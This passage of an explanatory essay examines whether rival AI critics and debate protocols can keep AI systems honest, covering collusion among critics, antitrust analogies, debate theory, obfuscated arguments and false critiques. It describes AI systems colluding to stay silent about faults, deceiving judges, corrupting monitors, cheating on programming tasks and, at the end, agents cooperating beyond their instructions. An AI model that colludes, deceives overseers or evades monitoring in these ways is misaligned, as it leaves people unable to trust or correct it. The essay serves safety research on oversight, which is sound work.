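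The same commenter suggests giving AI systems jobs in which they can affect the speed of a result but not its correctness. An AI system might propose where to look for the solution to a scheduling problem, while an ordinary program checks whether each candidate satisfies the rules. Colluding systems could waste time, but they couldn't get a wrong schedule past the check. Where such a check exists, people have much less need to decide whether to trust the AI systems. To check whether the customer-records program is safe to deploy, people would first have to state precisely what "safe" means.

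### What works against human cartels

Governments have long fought collusion between companies. Idowu and colleagues sort governments' methods into five groups and propose an AI counterpart for each, but they don't test the counterparts.

Drexler's approach most closely resembles market design. Auctioneers use sealed bids so that a cartel member can undercut its partners before they notice. When container shipping companies were signalling price rises through public announcements, the European Commission had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. Similar measures for AI include hiding critics' reports from one another, giving critics different information, and changing the names they work under. Such limits can also hinder useful cooperation, and a critic that can't communicate freely may be unable to report a conspiracy it has joined.

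Regulators can also let an outsider into the market. Three French mobile operators had tacitly avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012 and all three launched low-cost brands. An overseer could similarly keep adding new critics, but a copy of a model already in use wouldn't be much of an outsider.

A leniency policy gives cartel members a reason to report one another by sparing the first to confess. The truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel whose other members paid €2.93 billion. Among AI systems, the first to report collusion could keep its rewards while those that reported later got less. Human informants can hand over emails and documents, but an AI system's account may be very hard to verify. Systems might file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. A system that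 learned to collude by trial and error may also be unable to recognise that it is colluding, and so unable to report it.

Sanctions make silence riskier. In the game with twenty systems and a reward of 0.01, suppose that every system that stayed silent loses 0.05 if another reports. Each system must then be about 98.5% sure that each of the others will stay silent before silence is the better choice, up from 94% without the penalty. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which collusion between pricing algorithms almost disappeared as the penalty for high prices grew. Their main doubts are about whom to punish, because investigators may be unable to trace collusion to a particular system, and a developer can release a slightly altered model that starts with a clean record.

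Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested enforced penalties on language models running two competing firms. Without rules, the firms colluded severely in 50% of runs, typically by dividing the market between them. The researchers then introduced public rules that listed penalties and ways to return to good standing, and software that checked market results and applied the rules automatically. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. A written ban without enforcement did not reliably reduce collusion.

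A plain instruction did work in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where two forward-looking GPT-5-mini agents told to avoid collusion set prices 29% below the competitive level. The experiments used different models and kinds of market, so it isn't clear why the results diverge, but an overseer would be unwise to rely on an instruction without testing it. Enforcement is also limited when a critic keeps quiet about a fault. The software of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could measure how the firms had divided the market, but a critic's silence leaves nothing comparable to measure until somebody finds the fault.

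AI systems can leave complete records of their messages and actions, which might make them easier to monitor than executives. Regulators already scan bids in electricity markets and public tenders for suspicious patterns and investigate the worst cases. But similar training can lead AI systems to produce the same patterns as coordination, and systems that learn which patterns bring penalties may avoid them.

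The remaining group, governance, covers the rules that people and organisations follow. Some public buyers make bidders certify that they set their prices independently, which makes a later prosecution easier. Regulators rotate staff so that inspectors don't adopt the outlook of the industry they inspect. An AI company could also bar the team that trains a system from deciding what counts as suspicious behaviour, and could replace its monitoring systems regularly. Idowu and colleagues doubt that people can do this work across millions of interactions a day. If the company automates it, the systems being watched might corrupt the ones that enforce the rules, so the overseers would need to prevent collusion between them too.

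## The view that rival AI critics help a human judge find the truth

Holden Karnofsky uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra to compare the overseers of advanced AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some only want to please, and some want the money, and the child can't tell which is which. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky adds a possible way out, in which the applicants critique one another and the child only has to verify basic factual claims to see who is best.

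He calls the AI version of this "checks and balances". Even if Drexler's measures work and the critics don't collude, the engineer deciding whether to deploy the customer-records program still has to work out who is right when the AI that wrote it and its critics contradict one another. The hope is that a person who can't check a hundred thousand lines of code can check the one point on which two rivals disagree.

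Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, argues that a critic that "thinks like" the AI it critiques can notice the same openings for deception, even if it is no better than people at most other things. This similarity could also help the two collude, so he would vary the critics' abilities, information and rewards. He doesn't think the critics have to be very reliable, because even a small rise in the chance of getting caught makes deception much less attractive.

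### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned the general idea into a procedure. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, which makes the contest zero-sum.

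In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater gives up because it has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. A judge who decided as soon as they felt sure might have chosen Bali without considering the passport, or Alaska without knowing about the expedited service.

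A debate between AIs doesn't have to cover every consideration. If both debaters are good, each picks its strongest reply, so one line of argument can stand in for the enormous number of others they could have pursued. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch another professional try to exploit it and count the score at the end.

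Some of the rules would seem odd in a human debate. If Alice answers the point about Bali by switching to Hawaii, she loses, because she has abandoned Alaska. A debater also wins by refuting any one of its opponent's points, even if it ignores the rest. Without this rule, a debater could overwhelm the judge with arguments. When a case rests on several pieces of weak evidence, the debaters must state their confidence in each, and an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high.

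The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose two debaters can see a photograph and the judge can't. Alice truthfully describes a cat's green eye, and Bob, who claims the picture shows a dog, calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would be green above or below that spot. Bob needs another lie that fits everything else in the picture, while Alice only needs to find one detail that doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as something to test in each setting. Experiments have since given mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's claims.

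In the original proposal, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Other versions assign each debater a side. After Bowman (2023) described such a version in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a listener objected that scientific reviewers look for faults without arguing for things they disbelieve. Bowman answered that scientific review works because people usually believe what they argue. He thinks a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, is the better comparison because an AI system's motives may be alien. His version also lets the judge leave a debate unresolved when the better debater hasn't fully made its case, so the engineer would get fewer but more reliable verdicts.

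### What a judge could settle in theory

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, n. Polynomial work grows like n² or n³, while exponential work grows like 2ⁿ and soon becomes impractical. The class P contains problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE is a larger class that allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

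Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that accepts or rejects. By itself, H can answer questions in P. If one adviser proposes solutions for it to check, it can settle questions in NP. With a rival who may object, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement x such that H accepts it whatever objection y Bob raises. More rounds extend the pattern:

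∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE with optimal play.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a bad move, and a judge who makes every check correctly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The result shows that a debate can settle questions beyond the judge's own ability, provided that someone else can do the hard work and has a reason to reveal mistakes.

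### Halving a dispute over a million steps

Suppose the engineer's program also keeps accounts. The writer claims that a million transactions, starting from zero, leave a balance of £5,000,000, and the critic thinks the total is wrong. The engineer can't redo a million additions by hand, so the engineer asks the writer for the balance after transaction 500,000. If the critic accepts that figure, the error must be in the second half; if not, there is an error in the first. Either way, the disputed stretch begins with a balance both sides accept and ends with one the critic rejects.

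The writer then gives the balance in the middle of that stretch, and the critic again names the half with the error. Fewer than a thousand transactions are still in dispute after ten exchanges, and only one after twenty, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The engineer sees an agreed balance of £812,400, a payment of £50 and a new balance of £812,540, and can tell that the critic is right.

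If the critique is false and all the writer's figures are correct, every stretch the critic picks begins and ends with a correct balance. After twenty exchanges the critic is pointing at a correct addition, so it loses. The same can happen in an ordinary argument about code. If the writer answers the critique of the folder test by pointing to another part of the program that blocks such files, the critic must find a flaw in that answer or lose the reward.

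This gives the critic a reason not to invent faults. Suppose it gains 1 if the judge accepts its critique, loses 1 if the judge rejects it, and gets 0 for reporting no fault. The critic then gains on average from a false critique only if the judge is more than 50% likely to accept it. Karnofsky suggests training some critics with especially large losses for false alarms. If the critic lost 3 for a rejected critique, and the writer gained the same 3, the chance of acceptance would have to be above 75%. But the critic would also not report a real fault that it had a 70% chance of proving. Karnofsky would therefore train other critics with especially large losses for missing faults.

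Halving also works on much larger problems. In a dispute over how many prime numbers lie below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, a hundred exchanges would leave the judge with a single number to test. People already use the method to settle disputes over computations. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a referee that leads two parties through a binary search to the first step on which they disagree, then runs that step itself. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, began using a new dispute procedure, BoLD, in February 2025. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), an honest party needs at most about 60 transactions to defend itself in one of these disputes. These systems are good evidence that a weak referee can settle a large dispute when every step is exactly defined, but most arguments about whether a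 program is safe don't have such exactly defined steps.

The method also requires the critic to know the correct balance at every midpoint, so the critic must have done the whole calculation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that this could take an exponential number of steps under the 2018 proposal, and they design versions that need far fewer. If the steps of a simulation include random events, a dishonest debater can choose events that are each believable but together lead to an absurd result. A dishonest debater may also build an obfuscated argument, whose error neither the judge nor an honest opponent can locate.

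In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have one debater write out every step of a computation and the other point to a single wrong one. If the computation has about a million elementary logical steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed step and 3 to check it. They estimate around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is slightly too simple, since a computation whose number of steps grows as the cube of the input size would need about 63 bits, but a person could read either amount. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open whether language models would behave this way.

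The standard of correctness is often a person's opinion rather than a rule of arithmetic, but Irving and colleagues hope that a judge can still check small steps involving unfamiliar ideas. Someone who knows no advanced algebra can see that if A is the left adjoint of B, B is unique, and left adjoints are unique, then A is unique. The critic must name the *first* flaw, so it can't keep rejecting earlier statements each time it loses. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they don't claim to know whether people can judge such arguments reliably.

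The strongest mathematical argument for using two rival systems instead of one careful adviser also depends on the role of human standards. In formal problems, theorems show that a weak checker can verify the claims of a single, far more powerful system. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate points out that these theorems do not hold when correctness depends on a source of judgements that the checker can consult but not analyse, such as human opinion. If two systems compete, the checker can again verify their claims with only a few human judgements.

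### When telling the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple model to find out when honesty pays. The world is a long list of features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features, up to N each. They don't lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could test it. The judge ends with an estimate, and each debater receives

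|estimate − opponent's answer| − |estimate − own answer|

If the judge ends at 0.8, Alice said 0.9 and Bob said 0.3, Alice receives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and Bob receives −0.4.

If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on no more than N, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features without help. With one more relevant feature, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a program is safe only if all ten of its parts are safe, and each debater has nine turns. The honest debater can't show that all ten parts are safe, and the dishonest one only has to avoid revealing anything useful. On other questions, the judge stays undecided to the end. For example, if the answer depends on whether an odd number of features have the value 1, the last hidden feature can always reverse it.

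False critiques most resemble what Kovařík and Carey call distracting evidence. A debater reveals an unlikely problem, and its opponent must use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. Some problems take several turns to explain away. A dishonest debater can therefore raise one problem after another until the judge runs out of patience and relies on a first impression.

The model probably makes the question about ten parts look harder than it is. Its debaters can only reveal single features, but a real writer can claim that all ten parts are safe and challenge the critic to name one that isn't. Kovařík and Carey expect such broad claims, which commit a debater to a position, to be critical to debate's success. Distraction is harder to dismiss, because a critic that can make broad claims can also make broad allegations.

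They also suggest a test that overseers could run without knowing the right answer. In the model, the debater who speaks last has an advantage whenever the two sides can pull the judge in different directions. If reversing the speaking order changes the rewards a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

### Why the rewards should add up to zero

Suppose the critic knows of a real fault and has a 90% chance of convincing the judge. If winning earns 1 and losing earns −1, the critic can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from exposing the fault and 0 from keeping quiet. The writer can't make silence worthwhile for both of them, because their rewards always add up to zero. This is still true over a hundred debates, so any arrangement that leaves one debater better off leaves the other worse off. Repetition, which Drexler lists among the conditions that favour collusion, therefore gives them nothing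 extra to share, at least in rewards.

Suppose the company also gives both systems 1 whenever the judge finds no fault, to encourage good work. The critic then gets 1 for staying silent. It gets only 0.9 on average for exposing a fault, which is the original 0.8 plus 0.1 from the 10% chance that the judge isn't convinced and the new reward applies. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters whose rewards aren't zero-sum "gain incentives to collaborate", on the principle "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Penalizing both sides when a debate ends without a clear result could have the same effect.

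Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, since training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but they found that rewarding both seemed to make things worse. The judge has no independent measure of honesty, so two debaters could earn the reward by telling lies that agree. Critics in ordinary use don't have strictly opposed rewards. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, aims to produce critiques whose benefits to engineers outweigh the burden they impose, and a critique can do that without any loss to the code's writer.

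Overseers could also reward betrayal directly. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) describes a scheme that hires two agents to do the same calculation and gives a large reward to an agent that breaks a collusive agreement and tells the truth. As with the rewards in the reporting game, this works only if the reward exceeds what the agents could gain by continuing to collude.

### Goals after training

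Zero-sum rewards in training don't guarantee opposed goals afterwards. A debater may win often because it aims to make its opponent lose, because it aims to convince people, or because it expects good results to keep it in use until a better opportunity comes along. All three would earn the same rewards, but only the first would reliably keep a critic from siding with the writer later. Irving and colleagues would train one model to play both sides, so both debaters would share any goal it acquired outside the debate.

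*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) writes a system's overall objective as Φ + λΨ, where Φ is its success at the task, Ψ is something else it cares about and λ is the weight it gives Ψ. Suppose λΨ is worth 5 to both the writer and the critic if the faulty program goes into use, and nothing otherwise. The critic then gets 5 by staying silent but only 1.3 by exposing the fault (0.8 plus a 10% chance of the 5). The debate rewards still add up to zero, but both systems now gain overall if the critic stays silent.

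Holland and colleagues focus mainly on a debater that keeps winning. Many different arguments may win the same debate, so the debater can choose among them to pass other information to the judge. In their mathematical model, small biases in this choice don't change who wins, but the extra information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A long record of correct verdicts therefore doesn't show that a debater chose its arguments only to win.

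Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else developers would have to show before relying on debate to make an AI research agent honest. Training must reach a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. Training can fall short of this if a system holds back good arguments so that they are never reinforced. A system may also behave well in training but differently in use. They propose to keep debating and retraining while the system is in use, which makes sense only where a few mistakes can't do serious harm. The customer-records program might not qualify, since one fault could expose every customer. Because people can't judge every debate, a model would imitate their verdicts, and Buhl and colleagues note that this model might collude with the system in training. They don't think anyone can yet make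 a strong case for safety this way.

Karnofsky similarly worries that a critic may give up a reward now because it expects the system it protects to return the favor later. He considers it a major open question whether such collusion will defeat checks and balances. He is also concerned that if one adult accuses another of deceiving the child and the other denies it, the child may have no way to find out who is telling the truth. Karnofsky thinks that if people are overwhelmed by AI disputes they can't settle, they will at least have good evidence that misalignment is a serious problem. But two honest systems could also disagree about something too difficult for people to follow.

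## The view that false critiques can defeat the judge

Halving settled the dispute over a million transactions because the honest side could tell at every step which half contained the error. Often an honest system can't do that, and then true and false critiques may look much the same to the judge, even without collusion.

### Where false critiques come from

Some false critiques are mistakes stated fluently. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?* describes a security report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about a small program called htmltree. Claude Code claimed that one of the program's options was a security control against following file shortcuts, and it supplied a working demonstration in which the program followed a shortcut anyway. But according to the manual, the option only tests whether something is an ordinary file, so there was no control to bypass. An engineer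 who ran the demonstration but didn't read the manual would probably have accepted the critique.

A critic can also learn to make false critiques because they bring more reward. Suppose it again gains or loses 1 depending on the judge's verdict, and has a 60% chance of proving a real fault to the judge but an 80% chance of getting an invented one accepted. The real fault earns 0.2 on average and the invented one 0.6, so training strengthens whatever habits produced the invention. The critic doesn't need to know that the fault is invented. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano expect this problem wherever supervisors don't know the right answer, because almost any reward will favour what sounds plausible to the supervisors over what the AI system believes.

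Rewards for winning also encourage overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the honest debater says so, a rival that says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano propose scoring the debaters on a logarithmic scale, by how much probability each gave to the truth. Compared with the honest debater, the rival then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it loses roughly 0.09 on average. This works only if somebody eventually finds out whether the claim was true.

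Finally, a critic may deceive on purpose. It might allege a fault in the program, knowing there is none, to get a rival's work rejected, or it might know of a real fault and direct the engineer elsewhere. Training for success can also lead to deliberate deception. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, cite research in which AI systems that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later acted dishonestly in unrelated settings. People can also deceive a judge when their role requires it. In experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises, a single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse with this adviser than with two opposing debaters, and when the adviser was human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

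How hard a false critique is to catch depends partly on why the critic made it. A mistaken critic makes errors wherever it is confused, so some of them will be easy to check. A deceptive critic can choose the claims that the judge is least able to check. Training a critic to be persuasive can push it towards the same claims even if it does not intend to deceive, because false critiques keep earning rewards when the judge fails to catch them.

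### Knowing that an argument is wrong, but not where

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters found many ways to confuse the judges, such as by giving evasive answers or changing what they claimed to have meant, and the researchers wrote new rules to stop them. But they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the fatal error. A debater defending a wrong answer could often produce such an argument.

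They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. No published method can find those primes in a practical amount of time, yet a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. The simplest such test uses the fact that if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, and the remainder is 4. This shows that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

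In a slightly simplified version of their example, a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater has to rule out factors up to that point. It splits the range in two and claims that neither part contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but it can't tell which without making progress on a problem that nobody can solve, so it has to guess. If the factor is equally likely to be in either part, it guesses right half the time. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen part in the same way. After twenty rounds, the honest debater has about one chance in a million of having guessed right every time. If it has guessed wrong even once, the judge sees a true claim, that some small range of numbers contains no factor, and the honest debater loses.

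A critic might recognise from thousands of other programs that the engineer's accounts must be wrong. If it hasn't redone the additions, it would have to guess in the same way.

The honest debater can also present its own argument, consisting of the test and a proof that the test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply as the honest one did, saying that there is a mistake somewhere in the proof and that it doesn't know where. This critique is false, and the honest debater can't refute it by defending a particular step because the dishonest debater hasn't named one. The honest debater can only invite the judge to check whichever steps the judge likes.

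Random checks help very little. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check twenty. If one step is wrong, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, all twenty steps will be correct, just as they would be if the argument had no flaw. A judge who initially thought a flaw was 50% likely should still think it 49.5% likely after checking twenty steps and finding no error.

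The critic can grant that every single step is probably right. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest physics argument that already had around thirty steps when less than half of it was written out. The two sides' largest disagreement about the basic claims was over whether one was almost certainly true or 96% likely to be. If thirty independent steps are each 96% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are is only 29%. A critic could therefore concede that every part of the customer-records program is probably safe and still conclude that the whole is probably unsafe. To reject that critique, the engineer would have to tell a 96% chance of being safe from a 99.9% chance on each part.

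Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat a real judge. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so an opponent who says the proof is wrong ought to be able to show where. They found no comparable way to separate honest from dishonest arguments about physics. Both kinds were long and depended on many steps. The honest arguments also didn't always follow the reasoning that had led the debater to the answer, because experts often rely on shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust.

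Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving has since said that later experiments were too weak to detect the problem. It is therefore unclear how often the problem would arise in practice, particularly between AI systems.

If this problem is common, judges can trust only two kinds of argument: those short enough to check in full, and those robust enough that only a large number of errors could overturn them. In theory, debate would then lose much of its original promise. Barnes and Christiano think debate between realistic debaters is limited to a class of problems called MA, rather than the much larger class PSPACE. In MA, one party writes out a whole proof and the judge checks it with the help of some random choices. They believe many important decisions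 have no proof of this kind, since experts are often right to be 90% confident of things they couldn't justify step by step to a layperson.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the honest critic find the flaw. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that it is right. Alice then breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. She picks one where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one small enough for a human to judge. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she didn't. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

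Suppose Alice's answer depends on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but gives Alice's answer no chance. If Alice picks a claim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. The obfuscated argument therefore no longer benefits her, and Bob doesn't have to find the false claim.

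Unfortunately, Bob can use the same tactic dishonestly when all ten claims are true. His estimate for the whole answer is then as wrong as it could be, but his estimate for each claim is off by only 0.1. Alice can collect a small reward for catching that, which may not make up for what she lost at the start. To solve this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the stakes in every round and require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

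P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

An argument with a lower ρ is harder to overturn. When a conclusion needs all ten claims, a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to overturn it for certain, so ρ is 10. With a thousand claims, ρ is 1,000. But suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and 60 out of 90 do. At least a quarter of those 60 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 if 600 out of 900 studies found the drug effective. Bob can't overturn this conclusion with small doubts about each study, because he has to be badly wrong about some of them.

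Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every claim in it, she can win against any Bob, however powerful. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her rewards low on average, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. He needs more computation than she does, though not vastly more if each step has few claims. Their bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims per step. The factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

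The proof shows that this Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, because the procedure that constructs him requires the right answers in advance. Developers would have to hope that training finds him. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular program. The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected in a July 2026 revision.

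A larger limitation is that an honest author with only a fragile argument will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the procedure can't tell a true fragile argument from a false one. Obfuscated arguments therefore can't win, but a false critique can still defeat a fragile argument. The researchers suggest leaving mathematical claims, which are typically fragile, to proof-checking software and using debate for conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence.

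The claim that the customer-records program is safe may be fragile, because a leak in any one part would make it false. The writer could make the argument sturdier by supplying many tests of the same behaviour, so that doubts about one test matter less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this for code, but it wouldn't help if all the tests missed the same fault.

Li and colleagues, who include the three new co-authors, have since designed a simpler procedure for the same kinds of problem. Alice breaks up her claim as before, but Bob can now object that her argument is too fragile. If a calculation confirms this, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, using weights that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, when in fact most of the 99 don't.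 She must have misdescribed at least a quarter of those 66, so a random choice has at least a 25% chance of finding one. If she says instead that 50 of the 99 support it, her argument counts as too fragile, because one wrong paper could reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50.

With three layers of claims like the first, a single debate exposes a false answer at least one time in 64. About 300 debates would expose it 99% of the time, even though the full argument would contain nearly a million basic claims. The guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. A false critique therefore can't defeat an honest author who has a sturdy argument, provided the judge is right about the basic claims.

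Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through asking people questions. Progress on fragile arguments would need a further assumption about how people judge, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could study human judgement as one can read a program's code.

None of this guarantees that ordinary training would produce such debaters. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try training language models in the 2025 procedure. They used models with one to eight billion parameters and questions about long reading passages. The smallest model's accuracy as estimator stayed around 60%, and its behaviour as prover barely changed. In a sample debate from a slightly larger model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's guesses stayed close to 50%.

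Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches, but they also admit that the models were small and the debates shallow. The experiment also departed from the procedure, because they trained the estimator for accuracy on answers supplied by a stronger model, not to beat the prover. It didn't test obfuscated arguments. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train, because neither side has to adapt its strategy to the other's.

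### Is checking easier than doing the work?

The case for AI critics relies on the idea that evaluating work is easier than generating it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He points out that writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to accept every possible program. If it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the customer can send it back and ask for another. Wentworth answered that this won't help if the supplier is looking for something that will fool the customer. He added that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

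Christiano agreed about the software but said the comparison leaves out the AI critic. He argued that although it is very hard to tell whether code has a security problem, it is "quite easy to verify a correct claim" that it has one. He asked for a counterexample, a real vulnerability that takes great expertise or many hours to confirm after someone points it out. He had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once it was shown to them.

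Wentworth thought the lack of counterexamples meant little, because people would tend not to notice them. He cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that a lawyer can expose a flaw in an opponent's case and still fail to convince ordinary people. Another participant objected that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as ignoring their instructions. Christiano answered that researchers can look for faults that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software a critic can prove a flaw exists by attacking the program.

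Christiano's argument is the stronger one for real faults in software, because people can test his claim. But he defends it only for *correct* critiques. An engineer who can confirm a true critique in a minute can't necessarily dismiss a false one as quickly, and Barnes and Christiano's own experiments suggest that dismissing it may be impossible. The htmltree report shows that a demonstration doesn't always settle the matter either. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if an AI system names a new problem each time people fix one, they never have good reason to believe that none are left.

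In a discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that a single property people can't verify is enough to stop them from safely handing over the work, if their survival depends on that property. He isn't arguing that all or even most important properties are hard to verify. He suspects that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, and someone objected that this is different from thinking it is easier than generation. Checking could be easier than doing the work and still be too hard for the people who have to check.

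Yudkowsky is concerned with plans from AI systems far more capable than people. In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that people can't tell by inspecting such a system's output whether its consequences will be good, and that no output they could check would be powerful enough to save them. This is compatible with Christiano's claim about bugs, because an engineer might be able to confirm every true critique of a database program and still have no idea how to judge a critique of a plan to reorganise an economy.

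### One honest critic against two

Collusion makes judging harder. Suppose the company has three critics. The first reports that an outsider can read the customer records through an old backup routine. The other two, colluding with the writer, falsely reply that another part of the program blocks the routine. The engineer can't follow the technical argument and sides with the majority, so the program goes into use with the fault.

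Siding with the majority of critics is a reasonable policy when their errors are independent. If three such critics are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But two colluding critics can make the majority wrong whenever they choose, and two copies of the same model with correlated errors can do so by accident.

The policy also affects what the honest critic learns. If it loses 1 for each critique the engineer rejects, and the other two can always outvote it, then it loses 1 by reporting the fault and nothing by staying silent. Training would teach it to stay silent, even though it never agreed to collude.

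A critic already choosing between silence and a report also has less reason to report. If the engineer believes only half of all true reports, and rewards only those, a report in the first version of the reporting game is worth 0.025 instead of 0.05. The critic then does better by staying silent if it thinks the writer is more than about 8% likely to stay silent too, compared with 17% before. This calculation leaves out the chance that the plan succeeds despite the report, which could tempt the critic further if it still received a share.

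If the company instead rejected the program whenever any critic reported a fault, the two colluding critics could no longer outvote the first, but a single false alarm could block a sound program. Drexler's condition that one *confirmed* report should stop the program avoids both problems if somebody can confirm the report. His measures make it more likely that at least one critic will report a real fault, but the engineer still has to recognise that this critic is right.

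The honest critic is in the best position if it can demonstrate the fault. If it retrieves a made-up customer's record from a test copy of the program while the engineer watches, the other two critics' votes hardly matter. But if it knows only that programs built this way usually leak data, the other critics can ask which line is at fault, and it will have no answer.

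## Do AI systems report each other or work together?

Such a demonstration requires a critic willing to give it. Yudkowsky expects capable systems to collude by staying silent, while Drexler expects them to report one another if people set up the right conditions. Before 2026, almost all the evidence came from small experiments. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated for days on something they knew was outside their instructions. Outside investigators obtained records of the actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents.

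### The attack on Hugging Face

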